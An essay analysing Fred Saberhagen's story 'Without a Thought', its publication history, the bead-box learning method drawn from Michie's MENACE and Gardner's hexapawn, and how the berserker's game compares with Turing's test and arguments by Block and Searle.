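# Fred Saberhagen's "Without a Thought": the Berserker's test of minds and how it was beaten

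## The story and how it came to be written

*Without a Thought* (1963) is a science fiction short story by the American writer Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007). In the story, a berserker, an ancient self-directing war machine with orders to destroy all life, makes a pilot play a board game to find out whether his mind still works. The berserker's weapon scrambles brains, so the pilot cannot play. His pet plays for him, using small boxes of coloured beads, and both survive until help comes.

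Readers mostly remember the story for the Berserker. The story opened the Berserker series, which Saberhagen added to until 2005 and for which he is still best known, according to *Saberhagen, Fred* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. *The Berserker Saga*, on his own website, lists ten novels and numerous collections of stories. The beads have had less attention, which is a little odd, since they were the reason he wrote the story and the method is real. Anyone with enough patience and a bag of beads could carry it out by hand.

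### What happens

The battle takes place half a light year from the nearest sun, whose planets hold defenceless human colonies. The berserker is battle-scarred and nearly as large in cross section as New Jersey, and it has already reduced the surface of one inhabited planet to dust and steam. Two Earth ships face it. Del Murray, who has worked as a computer specialist, flies a one-man fighter. *Foxglove*, on the far side of the berserker, has a crew of two, the Commander and the Second Officer. Earth's crews have learned from fighting other berserkers to attack with three ships at once, and the third, *Gizmo*, is about eight hours away. As long as the first two stay close, the berserker cannot leap out of normal space towards the colonies, so they must hold their positions and survive until *Gizmo* arrives.

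Force fields close in behind Del's ship, so he can't retreat, and then he feels the first touch of the mind weapon. Nobody knows how this beam works. It comes on slowly, and a berserker can keep it up for about two hours before it has to switch it off for about as long. While the beam is on, it takes away the ability of any brain, human or electronic, to plan or predict, and the victim doesn't notice the loss. Del can't resolve to be careful under the beam, because he will feel all right. He also can't hand the ship to an autopilot, because the beam will affect the computers in the same way.

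Instead, Del has Newton, an aiyan, which is an alien animal like a large dog with an ape's forelegs and nearly human hands. Aiyans can follow very long sequences of orders but cannot learn or create at an abstract level. Del likes to boast that if he shows Newton a drawing of coloured lights and convinces him that it stands for a control panel, Newton will push buttons until the real panel matches. When the beam begins to gather, Del switches off his computers and says "Situation Zombie". Newton drags Del's hands into fetters beside the command chair and takes over the controls, working through a long memorised series of feints that might pass for competent flying. He will reach for the red button that fires all the missiles only if he feels deadly pain himself or finds a dead man in Del's chair. *Foxglove* joins in the pretence by radioing replies to messages that Del never sent.

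Saberhagen tells this stretch from inside Del's head, and it is probably the best writing in the story. Del believes his funny pet has taken a prank too far, and he finds it intolerable to be tied up during a battle. He knows he has to say something and gets as far as "Four score and seven", the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Then he drifts off and asks about Newton's toys, the leftover trade beads that the animal loves to sort. Newton has learned to undo the fetters only after hearing the sequence through to its last line, because nobody under the beam can recite anything that long. So the animal is testing his master's mind some time before the berserker sets its own test.

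The beam lifts, Del reaches the last line, and the berserker has not attacked, although an attack could hardly have failed. Perhaps the feints deceived it, or perhaps it was avoiding the predictable move, since its makers built it to fight at random. Men believe that the decay of atoms in a block of some isotope determines its tactics. Aboard *Foxglove*, the Second Officer doesn't think they fooled the machine at all, and he wants to attack at once, while Del has his wits. The Commander refuses because two ships have no real chance and *Gizmo* is now less than four hours away.

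Then the berserker speaks, in a voice patched together from recordings of its human prisoners, and offers Del a game it has invented. If he plays well enough, it will not kill him right away. The game is a simplified form of checkers (draughts), with a smaller board and fewer pieces. They will radio their moves to each other, and the berserker will always move first. The Commander guesses that it wants to keep checking Del's brain while it adjusts the beam, and that it will attack as soon as it is sure. The beam cannot return for almost two hours, and *Gizmo* needs another two hours after that, so somebody has to keep playing for the whole time the mind weapon is in use.

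Del's first plan is to give Newton a set of cards. He analyses the whole miniature game, draws each position Newton could face on its own card, and adds an arrow for the best move, so that Newton need only find the right card and copy the arrow. Del has nearly finished when he says "Oh, oh" and stares into space. He is remembering a chess exhibition at which the world champion, Blankenship, moved a rook to an innocent-looking square and walked on, leaving Del to discover a checkmate he could no longer prevent. On *Foxglove*, the Commander has also seen the flaw in the plan. Unlike a man, a player who works by rote will always make the same move in the same position and will never improve.

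From here until the climax, Saberhagen keeps the reader out of Del's cabin. We get only what the two officers get, the signaled moves and the score. They have not set up a board to follow the play, which the Second Officer keeps regretting. The beam comes on after Del's side loses the first game. His side loses the next three too, though not with the same moves each time, and then gets a draw when the beam has been on him for most of an hour and is getting stronger. After that, his side loses, draws, loses, draws three in a row, loses again and draws again. Eventually every game is a draw, while the berserker turns up the power and tries one modulation after another. Now and then Del's voice, from a tape he prepared beforehand, asks whether the enemy wants to give up. The Commander trusts his instruments, so he has to conclude that something without a functioning mind is learning to play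 a game over there.

*Gizmo* arrives five minutes late but exactly in position. The berserker abandons the game and the beam to meet the attack. Del finishes the Address, and Newton frees his right arm. Del roars "Checkmate!" and brings his fist down on the red button. After the berserker is reduced to a cloud of glowing gas, the Commander asks how Newton could have learned the game, and Del answers, "He couldn't, but his toys could."

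Newton learns nothing during the match. Del has drilled him beforehand in a routine: find the box whose picture matches the board, take a bead from it without looking, make the move that matches the bead's colour, and after a lost game throw away the beads he used. He follows the same routine from the first game to the last, while the contents of the boxes change. A quick retelling can lose this distinction and turn Newton into a clever pet who learns checkers. Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen’s Berserker* (2017) makes a different mistake when it describes a hero who struggles "to fake artificial intelligence to fool an enemy", because the learning in the boxes is real and Del has to fake his own working mind.

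### The beads came first

Saberhagen (1977) described the story's origin in *The Berserker Story*, an article for the magazine *Algol*. In the early summer of 1962 he was in his Chicago apartment, writing a story around what he considered a splendid idea, a functional checkers-playing computer made only of a simplified game board, a few small boxes and a stock of beads. He had set the story in interstellar space without thinking about it. Well into the writing, he noticed that the deadly menace he already planned to destroy on the next-to-last page had no name or description. He quickly made them up and typed a new opening paragraph that included the lifeless fortress, its long-dead masters and the word "berserker".

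Saberhagen very likely knew about computers, though James Wallace Harris wonders whether he did in a review of the story in Classics of Science Fiction's *The Great SF Stories 25 (1963)* (2022). *Saberhagen, Fred 1930–* lists him as an electrical technician in the US Air Force from 1951 to 1955 and then an electronics technician at Motorola in Chicago until 1962, when he turned to freelance writing. He also used the word "computer" for the boxes when he looked back on them.

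The beads came first, and much of the plot seems to be built around them. Del would naturally play the game himself or use a computer, so the beam has to disable both. He needs an obedient helper with hands, such as the aiyan, but it must be unable to learn, or it would get the credit. The berserker insists on moving first, so Del has to prepare for only half the positions, and he is thankful for that. The two-hour limit also helps the plot by giving him time to prepare.

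The berserker's reason for running the test is the least convincing part of the story. When it first used the beam, it faced a helpless man and could easily have destroyed his ship. Saberhagen attributes its restraint to its random tactics, and suggests that centuries of accumulated damage may have taught it to be wary. This explanation is adequate, but if the isotope that randomizes its tactics had been slightly different, the berserker would probably have won near the start of the story.

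Frederik Pohl, the editor of the magazine *If*, bought the story for $50. Saberhagen kept the acceptance note. Pohl liked the berserker ship very much but was "not quite as fond of the rest of the story", because he thought a wild, huge ship offered more colour and drama than a game of checkers. He changed Saberhagen's title, "To Move and Win", to "Fortress Ship", which Saberhagen still did not like fifteen years later. Pohl also urged him to write more berserker stories, assuring him that a connected series was the surest way to become famous. By 1977, when he had written eighteen by his own count, Saberhagen admitted that Pohl had been right.

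Saberhagen had believed that he invented the idea of automated war machines that no one can turn off, but he later decided that Theodore Sturgeon had probably used it first, in "There Is No Defense" (1948). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* also lists Sturgeon's story as an earlier example, along with the "Mad Mind" in Arthur C. Clarke's fiction of the same year.

"Fortress Ship" appeared in the January 1963 issue of *If*, which The Online Books Page's *If* identifies as volume 12, number 6. The issue gave it little prominence. FantLab's *If, January 1963* lists it as ten pages towards the back, well behind an instalment of Robert Heinlein's serial *Podkayne of Mars*, and the cover illustrated a novelette by Pohl himself. The third title, "Without a Thought", arrived with the first collection, *Berserker* (Ballantine Books, 1967). It shifts the emphasis from the ship back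 to the game and its mindless player, or possibly both players, since Saberhagen calls the berserker's war on life "unconscious".

Author Wars' *Fortress Ship* records that the story was reprinted under its magazine title in Judith Merril's ninth annual of the year's best science fiction, a retrospective anthology of *If*, and *The Great SF Stories 25 (1963)*, edited by Isaac Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg. It appeared as "Without a Thought" in Robert Silverberg's *Men and Machines* (1968) and, according to Author Wars' *Without a Thought*, in *Pawn to Infinity* (1982), an anthology of chess stories that Saberhagen edited with his wife Joan.

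### What readers made of it

Merril showed early confidence in the story by choosing it in 1964. Asimov died three months before the 1992 volume appeared, and it lacks his usual introductions, where he might have commented on the story. Harris gave the story three stars and called it "not a very auspicious beginning" for the series, although the boxes of beads interested him.

Other critics have sided with Pohl. In *Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers*, G. W. Thomas calls it "essentially a puzzle story" and a very minor piece of the saga, the sort that *Astounding*, the leading magazine of the 1940s, would have run a decade earlier. He thinks the series properly starts with the next story, "Goodlife", where Saberhagen cares more about his characters' humanity than about a gimmick. The Encyclopedia's entry on Saberhagen calls this first story "roughly told but memorable", and its entry on the machines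 suggests that the berserker myth is perhaps more powerful than any single story about them.

These judgements seem fair for the opening of a long series. The berserker gets a paragraph or two of history, and three small ships blow it up at the end. But Saberhagen had no series in mind in 1962. He was writing a puzzle story, and the puzzle is better made than its reputation suggests. The solution, hundreds of little boxes of beads, appears early, but few readers are likely to take it seriously because they first hear of the boxes from a man who is babbling in his chair and wants his pet to come and play. When Del finally explains the solution, the reader can check that it works, which isn't possible with most fictional weapons against giant spaceships.

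## How boxes of beads learn to play a game

The method that Del explains to the Commander was real, and it was about a year old when Saberhagen wrote the story. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, had used it in 1961 to make a few hundred matchboxes learn noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Much like Del, Michie wanted a machine that would learn a game from experience but had no computer to run it on. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Machine Learning Explained* that Michie had little claim to computer time in 1960 because he taught surgical science.

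### Michie's matchboxes

Michie called his machine MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and described it briefly in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). Each box has a drawing on the front of one position that the opening player can face. The beads inside stand for the possible moves, with a different colour for each square. To get the machine's move, an operator finds the box that matches the board, shakes it and tilts it forward, so that the beads run down to a V-shaped partition. The first bead to arrive determines the move. After the human opponent replies, the operator does the same with the box for the new position, and so on until the game ends.

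Then the operator adjusts the three or four boxes used in the game. After a win, he adds three beads of the chosen colour to each box. After a draw he adds one, and after a loss he takes the chosen bead away. The learning consists only of these changes, which make moves that turned out well more likely the next time the same position comes up, and those that turned out badly less likely.

Accounts of MENACE differ on the number of boxes. Michie gives 287, counting rotations and mirror images of a position as one. Brooks reports that Michie changed this to 288 in a 1986 paper, but Brooks himself counts 304, as does every rebuilt version he could find. That is one box for the machine's first move, 12 for its second, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left. Brooks doesn't explain the difference. If rotations and mirror images had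 counted as separate positions, Michie would have needed 2,201 boxes.

A first-move box starts with four beads of each colour, a second-move box with three, a third-move box with two and a fourth-move box with one. Michie gave later moves fewer beads because he thought the latest choice in a lost game probably deserves most of the blame. The opening box has three colours, for a corner, a side and the centre, so it starts with twelve beads. One loss reduces the chance of repeating that opening from 4 in 12 (33%) to 3 in 11 (27%). In a fourth-move box, one loss removes the move altogether. Deciding which moves deserve the blame or praise for a result is called credit assignment, and Michie's graded beads are a rough but sensible way to do it.

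Michie's first tournament against MENACE lasted 220 games over two days, according to Martin Gardner's *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (1962), from his mathematical games column in *Scientific American*. MENACE lost easily at first. After 17 games it had given up every opening except the corner, and after 20 it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound variations, which worked until the machine learned to cope with those too. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

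Brooks is sceptical of that last result, since neither he nor anyone else he knew of had seen a simulated MENACE play so well. But a careful player never has to lose at noughts and crosses, so Michie must have been playing badly on purpose when he lost those eight games, and a machine can look very strong against deliberately bad play. The results of Brooks's own simulation are less flattering but easier to trust. An untrained MENACE lost 76% of its games against a perfect opponent and drew the rest. After about 200 games of training against that opponent, it drew every time.

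### Gardner's hexapawn

Gardner doubted that many of his readers would collect 300 matchboxes, so he invented a smaller game, hexapawn. It uses a three-by-three board with three chess pawns on each side. A pawn moves one square forward or captures one square diagonally. A player wins by reaching the far row, taking all the enemy pawns or leaving the opponent without a move, so there are no draws.

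The hexapawn machine always moves second and needs only 24 boxes, with two for its first move, eleven for its second and eleven for its third. Coloured arrows on each box show the legal moves, and the box holds just one bead for each arrow. The operator closes his eyes, takes out a bead and makes the move that matches its colour. If the machine wins, he puts all the beads back. If it loses, he removes only the bead for its last move. If he comes to an empty box, the machine resigns and he removes the bead for its previous move. In the run Gardner charted, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it had lost.

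This rule never throws away a good move, though Gardner doesn't mention this. The first beads to go are for moves that let the opponent win immediately. A box becomes empty only when every move from that position loses, which means the move that led there was bad as well. The removals therefore work backwards through the game, one step at a time, until they reach a position with a sound alternative. Each defeat removes only one bead, which is bearable with 24 boxes but would be slow with a couple of hundred.

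### Del's cards and boxes

Del's first plan, the cards with one arrow each, is simpler than either of these machines. He shortens the work by leaving out some lines of play that would follow from poor early moves. With the cards, Newton would play perfectly from the first game, which Del has to avoid.

So he puts his solution aside and builds a player that starts without it. On each box he pastes a diagram with an arrow of a different colour for every possible move, good or bad, and he puts six beads of each colour inside. Newton draws beads as he was drilled to and leaves each one out of its box until the game is over. After a loss he throws those beads away. Otherwise, they presumably go back in their boxes.

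When Brooks explains MENACE, he separates the person playing against the machine from an imagined operator, Alan, who only has to look things up on a few sheets of paper and move beads. Newton, Del's animal helper, does much the same job. He would probably have struggled with Michie's boxes, though, because their operator has to recognise a position when it is upside down or reversed. Gardner included some mirror images among his 24 diagrams to spare his readers that work, and Del would have been wise to do the same.

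| | MENACE | Hexapawn machine | Del's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | 287 | 24 | "a couple of hundred" |
| Order of play | first | second | second |
| Starting beads for each move | 4, 3, 2 or 1, with fewer in later boxes | 1 | 6 |
| After a win | add 3 beads to each box used | no change | no change |
| After a draw | add 1 bead to each box used | draws can't happen | no change |
| After a loss | remove the chosen bead from each box used | remove only the last bead chosen | remove the chosen bead from each box used |

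Saberhagen never gives the rules of the miniature game or the size of its board, but Gardner suggested a version of checkers that can serve as an example. It is played on a four-by-four board with two pieces on each side. According to the solution he published later, the game is a draw with best play. After the first player's strongest opening, the second player has three possible replies, of which two lose and one draws.

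Suppose Newton has a box for this position with 18 beads, six for the sound reply and twelve for the two losing ones. Suppose also that he makes no mistakes later in the game, so he loses only when he draws a losing bead here. The chance of a losing reply is 12/18 at first, or 67%. Each defeat removes one losing bead, so the chance falls to 8/14, or 57%, after four defeats and to 4/10, or 40%, after eight. After twelve it is zero, and Newton always plays the sound reply.

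The learning stops there because Newton puts the beads back after a draw, leaving the boxes as they were before the game. If a losing bead is still in a box, he will eventually pull it out, lose and throw it away. But once every bead he can reach leads to a draw, the match can go on for ever without changing the boxes again. Del's rule ought to produce a long run of draws against a perfect opponent, as happens at the end of the story.

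The same rule doesn't favor wins over draws, which would matter against a weaker opponent. Brooks found a similar problem even in MENACE, which is rewarded for winning. He tested it against a player who made a random move a quarter of the time. MENACE won 56% of these games if it had trained against that player, but only 38% if it had trained against a perfect one, because it had never won a game in training. The flaw doesn't matter for Del, since Newton doesn't have to win.

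### Blaming the wrong bead

Del's rule can also remove beads for good moves, and this could have killed him. Suppose Newton draws the sound reply in the example above, then reaches another box in the same game with one sound move and two losing ones. He draws a losing bead, loses the game and throws away both beads. Removing the losing bead improves the later box, but the earlier box has lost a good bead because of a later mistake.

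With Del's numbers, Newton has to lose twelve games that pass through the later box to clear it of its twelve losing beads. Each loss also removes one of the six beads for the sound reply from the first box. After six defeats the sound reply is gone, while the later box still holds six losing beads and six good ones. From then on he loses every game with that opening, until the first box is empty. Del doesn't explain what Newton should do with an empty box.

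Michie's machine can go wrong in the same way, since it also takes a bead from every box used in a lost game. But its early boxes start with more beads than its late ones, and every drawn game adds more. Brooks still changed Michie's rules in his simulation so that a box always kept its last bead. Del's boxes, by contrast, all start with six beads of each colour and never gain any.

The real game may have been easier for a bead machine to learn than the chain of traps in my example, because in ordinary checkers a player must capture when he can, so many positions offer no choice. Removing the poor early moves would also help, if Del did this for the boxes as he did for the cards.

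### Counting the games

The story gives enough numbers to check whether the boxes could have learned in time. The officers on *Foxglove* report results that add up to seven losses and six draws before the match "gradually" becomes an endless series of draws.

After the battle, Del shows the Commander a box from the group for the fourth move, which is Newton's second turn. All six of its orange beads are gone. Newton opens a box like this at most once in a game, so he must have lost at least six games by making the orange move in this one position. If he lost only the seven games reported, six of those losses came from this move, which leaves one loss to correct every other line of play. This is possible, but hard to reconcile with a couple of hundred boxes that have "learned to play the game perfectly".

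Even under the most favourable assumptions, learning takes more than the 13 games the officers mention. Say the box had only two colours, with orange losing and blue always safe. With six beads of each colour, Newton picks an orange one on every second visit, on average. When only one orange bead is left, it takes him an average of seven visits to pick it. Removing all six takes 12/6 + 11/5 + 10/4 + 9/3 + 8/2 + 7/1 visits, or about 21, and each visit is a separate game. For the box with two losing moves, the same calculation gives about 31.

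The match lasts about two hours. Michie's 220 games took him roughly 16 hours, or a little over four minutes each. At that speed Newton would play about 27 games. At two minutes a game he could play 60, which might be enough if the berserker kept playing the same few lines. Michie noted that a machine learns much faster against expert or stereotyped play than against random play, because it meets only a small part of the game. But in Saberhagen's story Newton plainly takes longer over his moves than the berserker, and the first draw comes after the beam has been on for most of an hour. Newton must have quickly played many games that the officers don't mention, and lost some of them.

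Fewer beads would have solved most of this. With one bead of each colour, as in hexapawn, the orange move would have disappeared after a single defeat, and 13 games would seem much more reasonable. Del would also have had less to prepare. Two hundred boxes with two or three colours each need 2,400 to 3,600 beads, and he had less than an hour to count them out, paste on the diagrams and train Newton.

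Six beads do have an advantage, however, because a machine that learns from a single defeat will also discard a good move after one. Michie met this problem when he simulated his machine on a Pegasus 2 computer. In two trial runs against a random opponent, it never reached infallible play, and he thought the rewards and punishments were almost certainly too strong. Six beads protect Del's good moves for longer, but the machine then learns too slowly for the time he has.

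Matthew Scroggs, in *MENACE in fiction* (2018), praises Saberhagen for putting a correctly explained machine learning algorithm in a story. His praise is fair for the mechanism, but the numbers needed rechecking.

### Where Saberhagen probably found it

Gardner's column appeared in March 1962, and Saberhagen was working on the story by early summer. Michie's paper in *The Computer Journal* came out too late to be the source. His first article on MENACE, from 1961, was early enough, but it appeared in *Penguin Science Survey*, a British publication that Saberhagen, in Chicago, was less likely to see than *Scientific American*.

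The story's details also favour Gardner as the source. Del's boxes play a simplified form of checkers and move second, as Gardner's hexapawn machine does, whereas MENACE plays noughts and crosses and moves first. Gardner labelled his hexapawn boxes by even-numbered moves, and his operator shuts his eyes to take a bead, then looks for the arrow of the same colour. Gardner also told his readers that it should not be difficult to build a matchbox machine for checkers on a very small board, but that the smallest workable form of chess would be far too complicated. After the battle, Del is glad that the berserker didn't want to play chess, because he could never have rigged that up.

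A less obvious parallel concerns the berserker itself. Gardner opens his column with fears about machines that get out of hand, including Norbert Wiener's warning about war. He adds that if a machine's randomizing device depends on the decay of radioactive atoms, most physicists believe the machine's behaviour is unpredictable even in principle. Saberhagen gives the berserker such a device and makes the same point in very similar terms. He remembered inventing the berserker off the top of his head, but he may well have still had the column in mind.

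Saberhagen's original title, "To Move and Win", is weaker evidence. The full title of Gardner's column ends with "and to win", but "White to move and win" is a stock caption for chess problems, so a writer who knew chess could have thought of the title without reading the column.

Saberhagen names no source in the story or in his 1977 account of writing it. Without a letter or an interview, the dates and resemblances make Gardner's column the probable source but don't prove it. A commenter on Hacker News asserts that Saberhagen knew of Michie's MENACE, but links only to general articles about Michie and the machine. A reader of Gardner's column would have learned about Michie from it anyway.

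Saberhagen at least does not credit Del with the invention. When the Commander admires the idea, Del replies that he should have thought of it sooner, since the basics are "a couple of centuries old" and computers are supposed to be his business.

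## What the berserker tests, and how it reverses Turing's test

If the Commander has guessed right, the berserker uses the game to measure its weapon's effect. Similarly, an anaesthetist who has a patient count backwards is listening for when the counting stops, and the numbers themselves don't matter.

The berserker is testing whether its opponent's mind is undamaged, and that mind could be human or electronic. Its mind weapon scrambles both kinds of brain, and the Commander expects an attack once the berserker is sure that it faces a dumb animal "and not a man or computer". A computer in working order would pass as easily as Del. So Manuel Alfonseca can't be quite right when he claims, in *Fred Saberhagen versus the Turing Test* (2018), that the berserker wants to discover whether it faces a human being or a more or less automatic device.

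### Mistakes, changes and improvement

The Commander gives three signs of a mind at play: a man makes mistakes, changes his strategy, and above all gets better as he plays. Del's cards would show none of these.

The list is a little too strong as a claim about people. Del has just solved the game, so with a clear head he could play it perfectly from the start, as most adults can play noughts and crosses. The berserker could infer from perfect play only that somebody had found the solution at some point, not whether Del was still awake. But the Commander suspects that the berserker has heard of aiyans, and mechanical play would suggest that an aiyan was playing.

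All three signs come from the beads. Newton makes mistakes and changes his play because the beads are drawn at random, and he improves because some are discarded.

The signs don't all last, though, and the berserker handles its own test rather badly. Newton loses the first four games, and the beam is on for three of them. Those losses look like strong evidence of a failing brain. The machine may hold back at this point because a fully scrambled man would forget to move at all, as Del probably would have, but Saberhagen doesn't explain why it does.

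The endless draws at the end have the opposite problem. By then Newton's results look just like those of the cards that Del put aside. The berserker could have dealt with this by changing the rules. If it had added one piece to the board, Newton would have searched through a couple of hundred boxes without finding a matching picture.

### Turing's game and the berserker's

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less vague one. He began with a party game in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In a later version, a man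 takes the woman's part.

| | Turing's imitation game | The berserker's game |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | a human being | a machine |
| Subject | a machine, alongside a person for comparison | whoever or whatever is playing for Del's ship |
| Question | which of the two is the machine? | is any brain, human or electronic, still working? |
| Medium | typed conversation on almost any subject | radioed moves in one small board game |
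| Length | five minutes, in Turing's forecast | about two hours under the beam |
| Passing | the examiner goes wrong as often as in the party game | the examiner never becomes sure that the beam works |
| Stakes | none | Del's life and the nearby colonies |

In "Without a Thought", the berserker is the examiner and a person's arrangements fool it, whereas in Turing's game a machine tries to fool a human examiner. In both tests, the examiner sees only messages and has to infer what is producing them.

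Turing considered and dropped a different reversal, in which a man pretends to be a machine. He thought the man would do very poorly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Nobody in Saberhagen's story attempts this, and Newton's slowness, if anything, helps.

The berserker's game is closer to the *viva voce*, or oral exam, which Turing also mentions. He describes it as the imitation game without the second player, used to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and follows each answer with another awkward question. Although the berserker can choose its own moves, it can't ask Newton to explain his.

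### Other tests that run backwards

CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and picture puzzles that websites use to screen out automated visitors, are often called reverse Turing tests. As in the berserker's test, the examiner is a computer, but its job is to admit people and reject programs, so a program that solves the puzzle has defeated the test. The berserker is checking its opponent's condition and doesn't care which kind of brain it finds.

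The phrase "inverted Turing test" comes from Stuart Watt's *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). Watt argues that Turing's test implicitly relies on the observer's natural ability to predict and understand others, so he makes the machine the judge. To pass, it must tell people from machines about as well as a human judge can, and fail where a human judge would. The berserker in Saberhagen's story is also a judge, but nobody evaluates its judgement.

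Robert French replied in the same year that a program with no intelligence could pass Watt's test. His argument relies on what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argues that such questions would expose any computer that had not experienced the world as humans have. But a program needs no such experience to ask them. It could carry a list of questions and a record of how a large sample of people had answered them, and detect computers well by comparing each new set of answers with that record. Similarly, the berserker can run its test competently without understanding what a mind is.

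### Can only a working brain improve?

The berserker seems to reason that only a working brain can improve at the game, and that since its opponent is improving, there is a working brain on the ship and the beam has not yet taken effect.

The Commander, who trusts his instruments, draws the opposite conclusion from the same games. Three claims cannot all be true: that the beam works, that only minds learn, and that the opponent is learning. The berserker doubts the first and keeps adjusting its beam, which was already working. The Commander gives up the idea that learning takes a mind.

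Its assumption was respectable in 1963. Michie lists learning from experience among the thought processes that "we regard as being specifically human accomplishments", and says that even simple games draw on them. He spends the rest of his paper getting matchboxes to learn from experience. Turing had met the same assumption earlier. His list of things that people said no machine would ever do includes close matches for the Commander's three signs: making mistakes, learning from experience and having as much diversity of behaviour as a man.

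Turing's answers fit the boxes surprisingly well. He thought a machine's behavior lacked diversity only because it lacked storage, and Del has a couple of hundred boxes. He first suggests that a machine could make mistakes deliberately. In one of his imagined exchanges, a witness is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, pauses for about half a minute and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper he has the better idea that a machine that has learned its skill will make mistakes anyway, without special coaching. Newton's early blunders are of this second sort, since nobody planned them.

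Turing proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through punishments and rewards. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it did shortly before. Del's bead rule works this way, with the berserker as the unwitting teacher. Turing adds that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The thirteen results Saberhagen's officers report would therefore amount to about thirteen yes-or-no answers, spread over a couple of hundred boxes. This is another reason to think that Newton played many more games than they mention.

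The berserker has also picked a poor test for its weapon. The beam takes away the ability to plan or predict, but the boxes play without doing either, even though Saberhagen writes that playing "would seem to require" a brain that can do both. They use trial and error to find the moves a planner would have chosen, only more slowly, so they have no planning for the beam to disrupt.

### Whose thinking was it?

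One way to defend the berserker's premise is to give Del the credit, as Alfonseca does. He argues that the playing instructions and the learning procedure are parts of one program, so the intelligence belongs to Del, who designed it, not to the animal that carries it out. He concludes that a Turing test can only prove the intelligence of programmers.

Del did a lot of thinking, but he didn't put his solution into the boxes, and the games determined which beads were gone by the end. Alfonseca himself mentions Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1956, which learned to beat Samuel. It would be strange to say that the skill that beat Samuel was Samuel's own.

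Giving Del the credit for the moves doesn't help the berserker. It needs to know whether a brain is working now, and Del did his thinking an hour or two earlier, so sensible moves don't show that he can still think.

The cards fit Alfonseca's argument better, and they resemble a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block supposes that programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit into a Turing test of a fixed length. The machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and types its next line. It would pass, but Block argues that it has no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

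A conversation that long has far too many branches for anyone to build Block's machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Descartes making a related point in the seventeenth century. He thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of its organs for each particular action, and could never have enough of them to handle every situation in life. The berserker's test lacks this protection because the berserker chose a board so small that Del can prepare for every position using cardboard.

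Block's machine also shows how Del might have faked the learning. Its replies depend on the whole conversation so far, so it could appear to learn something halfway through. On some of the cards, Del could have drawn a second arrow, in red, pointing to a bad move, and told Newton to follow the red arrows for the first five games and the black ones afterwards. Three or four colours would even have made the improvement look gradual, and drawing all the arrows would surely have taken less time than counting out a few thousand beads.

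So an opponent can seem to improve when nothing is learning. A careful examiner might detect the coloured arrows by repeating one line of play to see whether the opponent improved at that line in particular. The boxes would pass this check, because their improvement comes from their defeats.

### The animal in the room

The other defence is that the boxes, the animal and the rules together make up a very simple learner. On that view, the berserker correctly detects that something on the ship is learning, and its only mistake is about what that something is.

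This resembles a dispute over the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese writing, and he uses the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass back sensible replies, without understanding a word. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad takes Searle to have shown that a mindless symbol manipulator could pass Turing's test undetected.

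Newton matches pictures and colours and has no idea what a draw is, which puts him in much the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese room. Some of Searle's critics answer that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

This reply is less convincing when applied to Newton. If he could keep every box and bead count in his head, he might still not know that he was playing a game. But he would lose less and less often, and it would be odd to deny that he had got better at it. Skill at checkers doesn't seem to require more than the right outputs, though understanding may.

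The boxes also differ from Block's machine, and from the usual picture of Searle's rule book, because they acquire a skill that nobody wrote into them. This difference is a stronger objection to Block than to Searle, whose argument is meant to cover every program, including those that learn. Turing asks how a learning machine's rules can change if they describe everything it will ever do. He answers that only lesser rules change, and compares the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. In the story, Newton's drill corresponds to the permanent rules and the beads to the rules that change.

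It therefore seems fair to call the whole arrangement a learner, but not one that should worry a berserker. The berserker needs to know whether Del's ship can fight, and it uses skill at checkers as a stand-in. That works well enough for people, since a man too confused to play is too confused to aim, but the boxes can do nothing except play.

Harnad proposes a Total Turing Test, which would cover robotic abilities as well as language. The berserker could have run a crude version by sending one missile near Del's ship and watching the response. Newton's evasive manoeuvres follow a memorised order, so he probably wouldn't have responded usefully.

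### Two ships that both claim to be human

Saberhagen returned to the problem in "Inhuman Error" (*Analog*, October 1974), a story much closer to Turing's game. Saberhagen (1975) used the longer title "What Do You Want Me to Do to Prove I'm Human Stop" for it in *The Book of Saberhagen*.

Captain Liao commands a dreadnought approaching a colony of about ten thousand people. Two small ships are ahead of him. The pilot of one, the *Etruria*, says he is bringing a part the colony needs for its defences. The other is a lifeboat, and two students aboard it say the same. One must be a berserker on its way to destroy the colony. A berserker fleet is also coming, so Liao can't stop both ships, and he has about half an hour to decide which one to shoot. Flares from the local sun have reduced the ships' messages to dots and dashes.

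Liao is communicating by text with a human and a machine, both claiming to be human. Each accuses the other, which doesn't help him tell them apart. Turing expected this, remarking that the woman in his party game can say "don't listen to him!", but the man can say it too.

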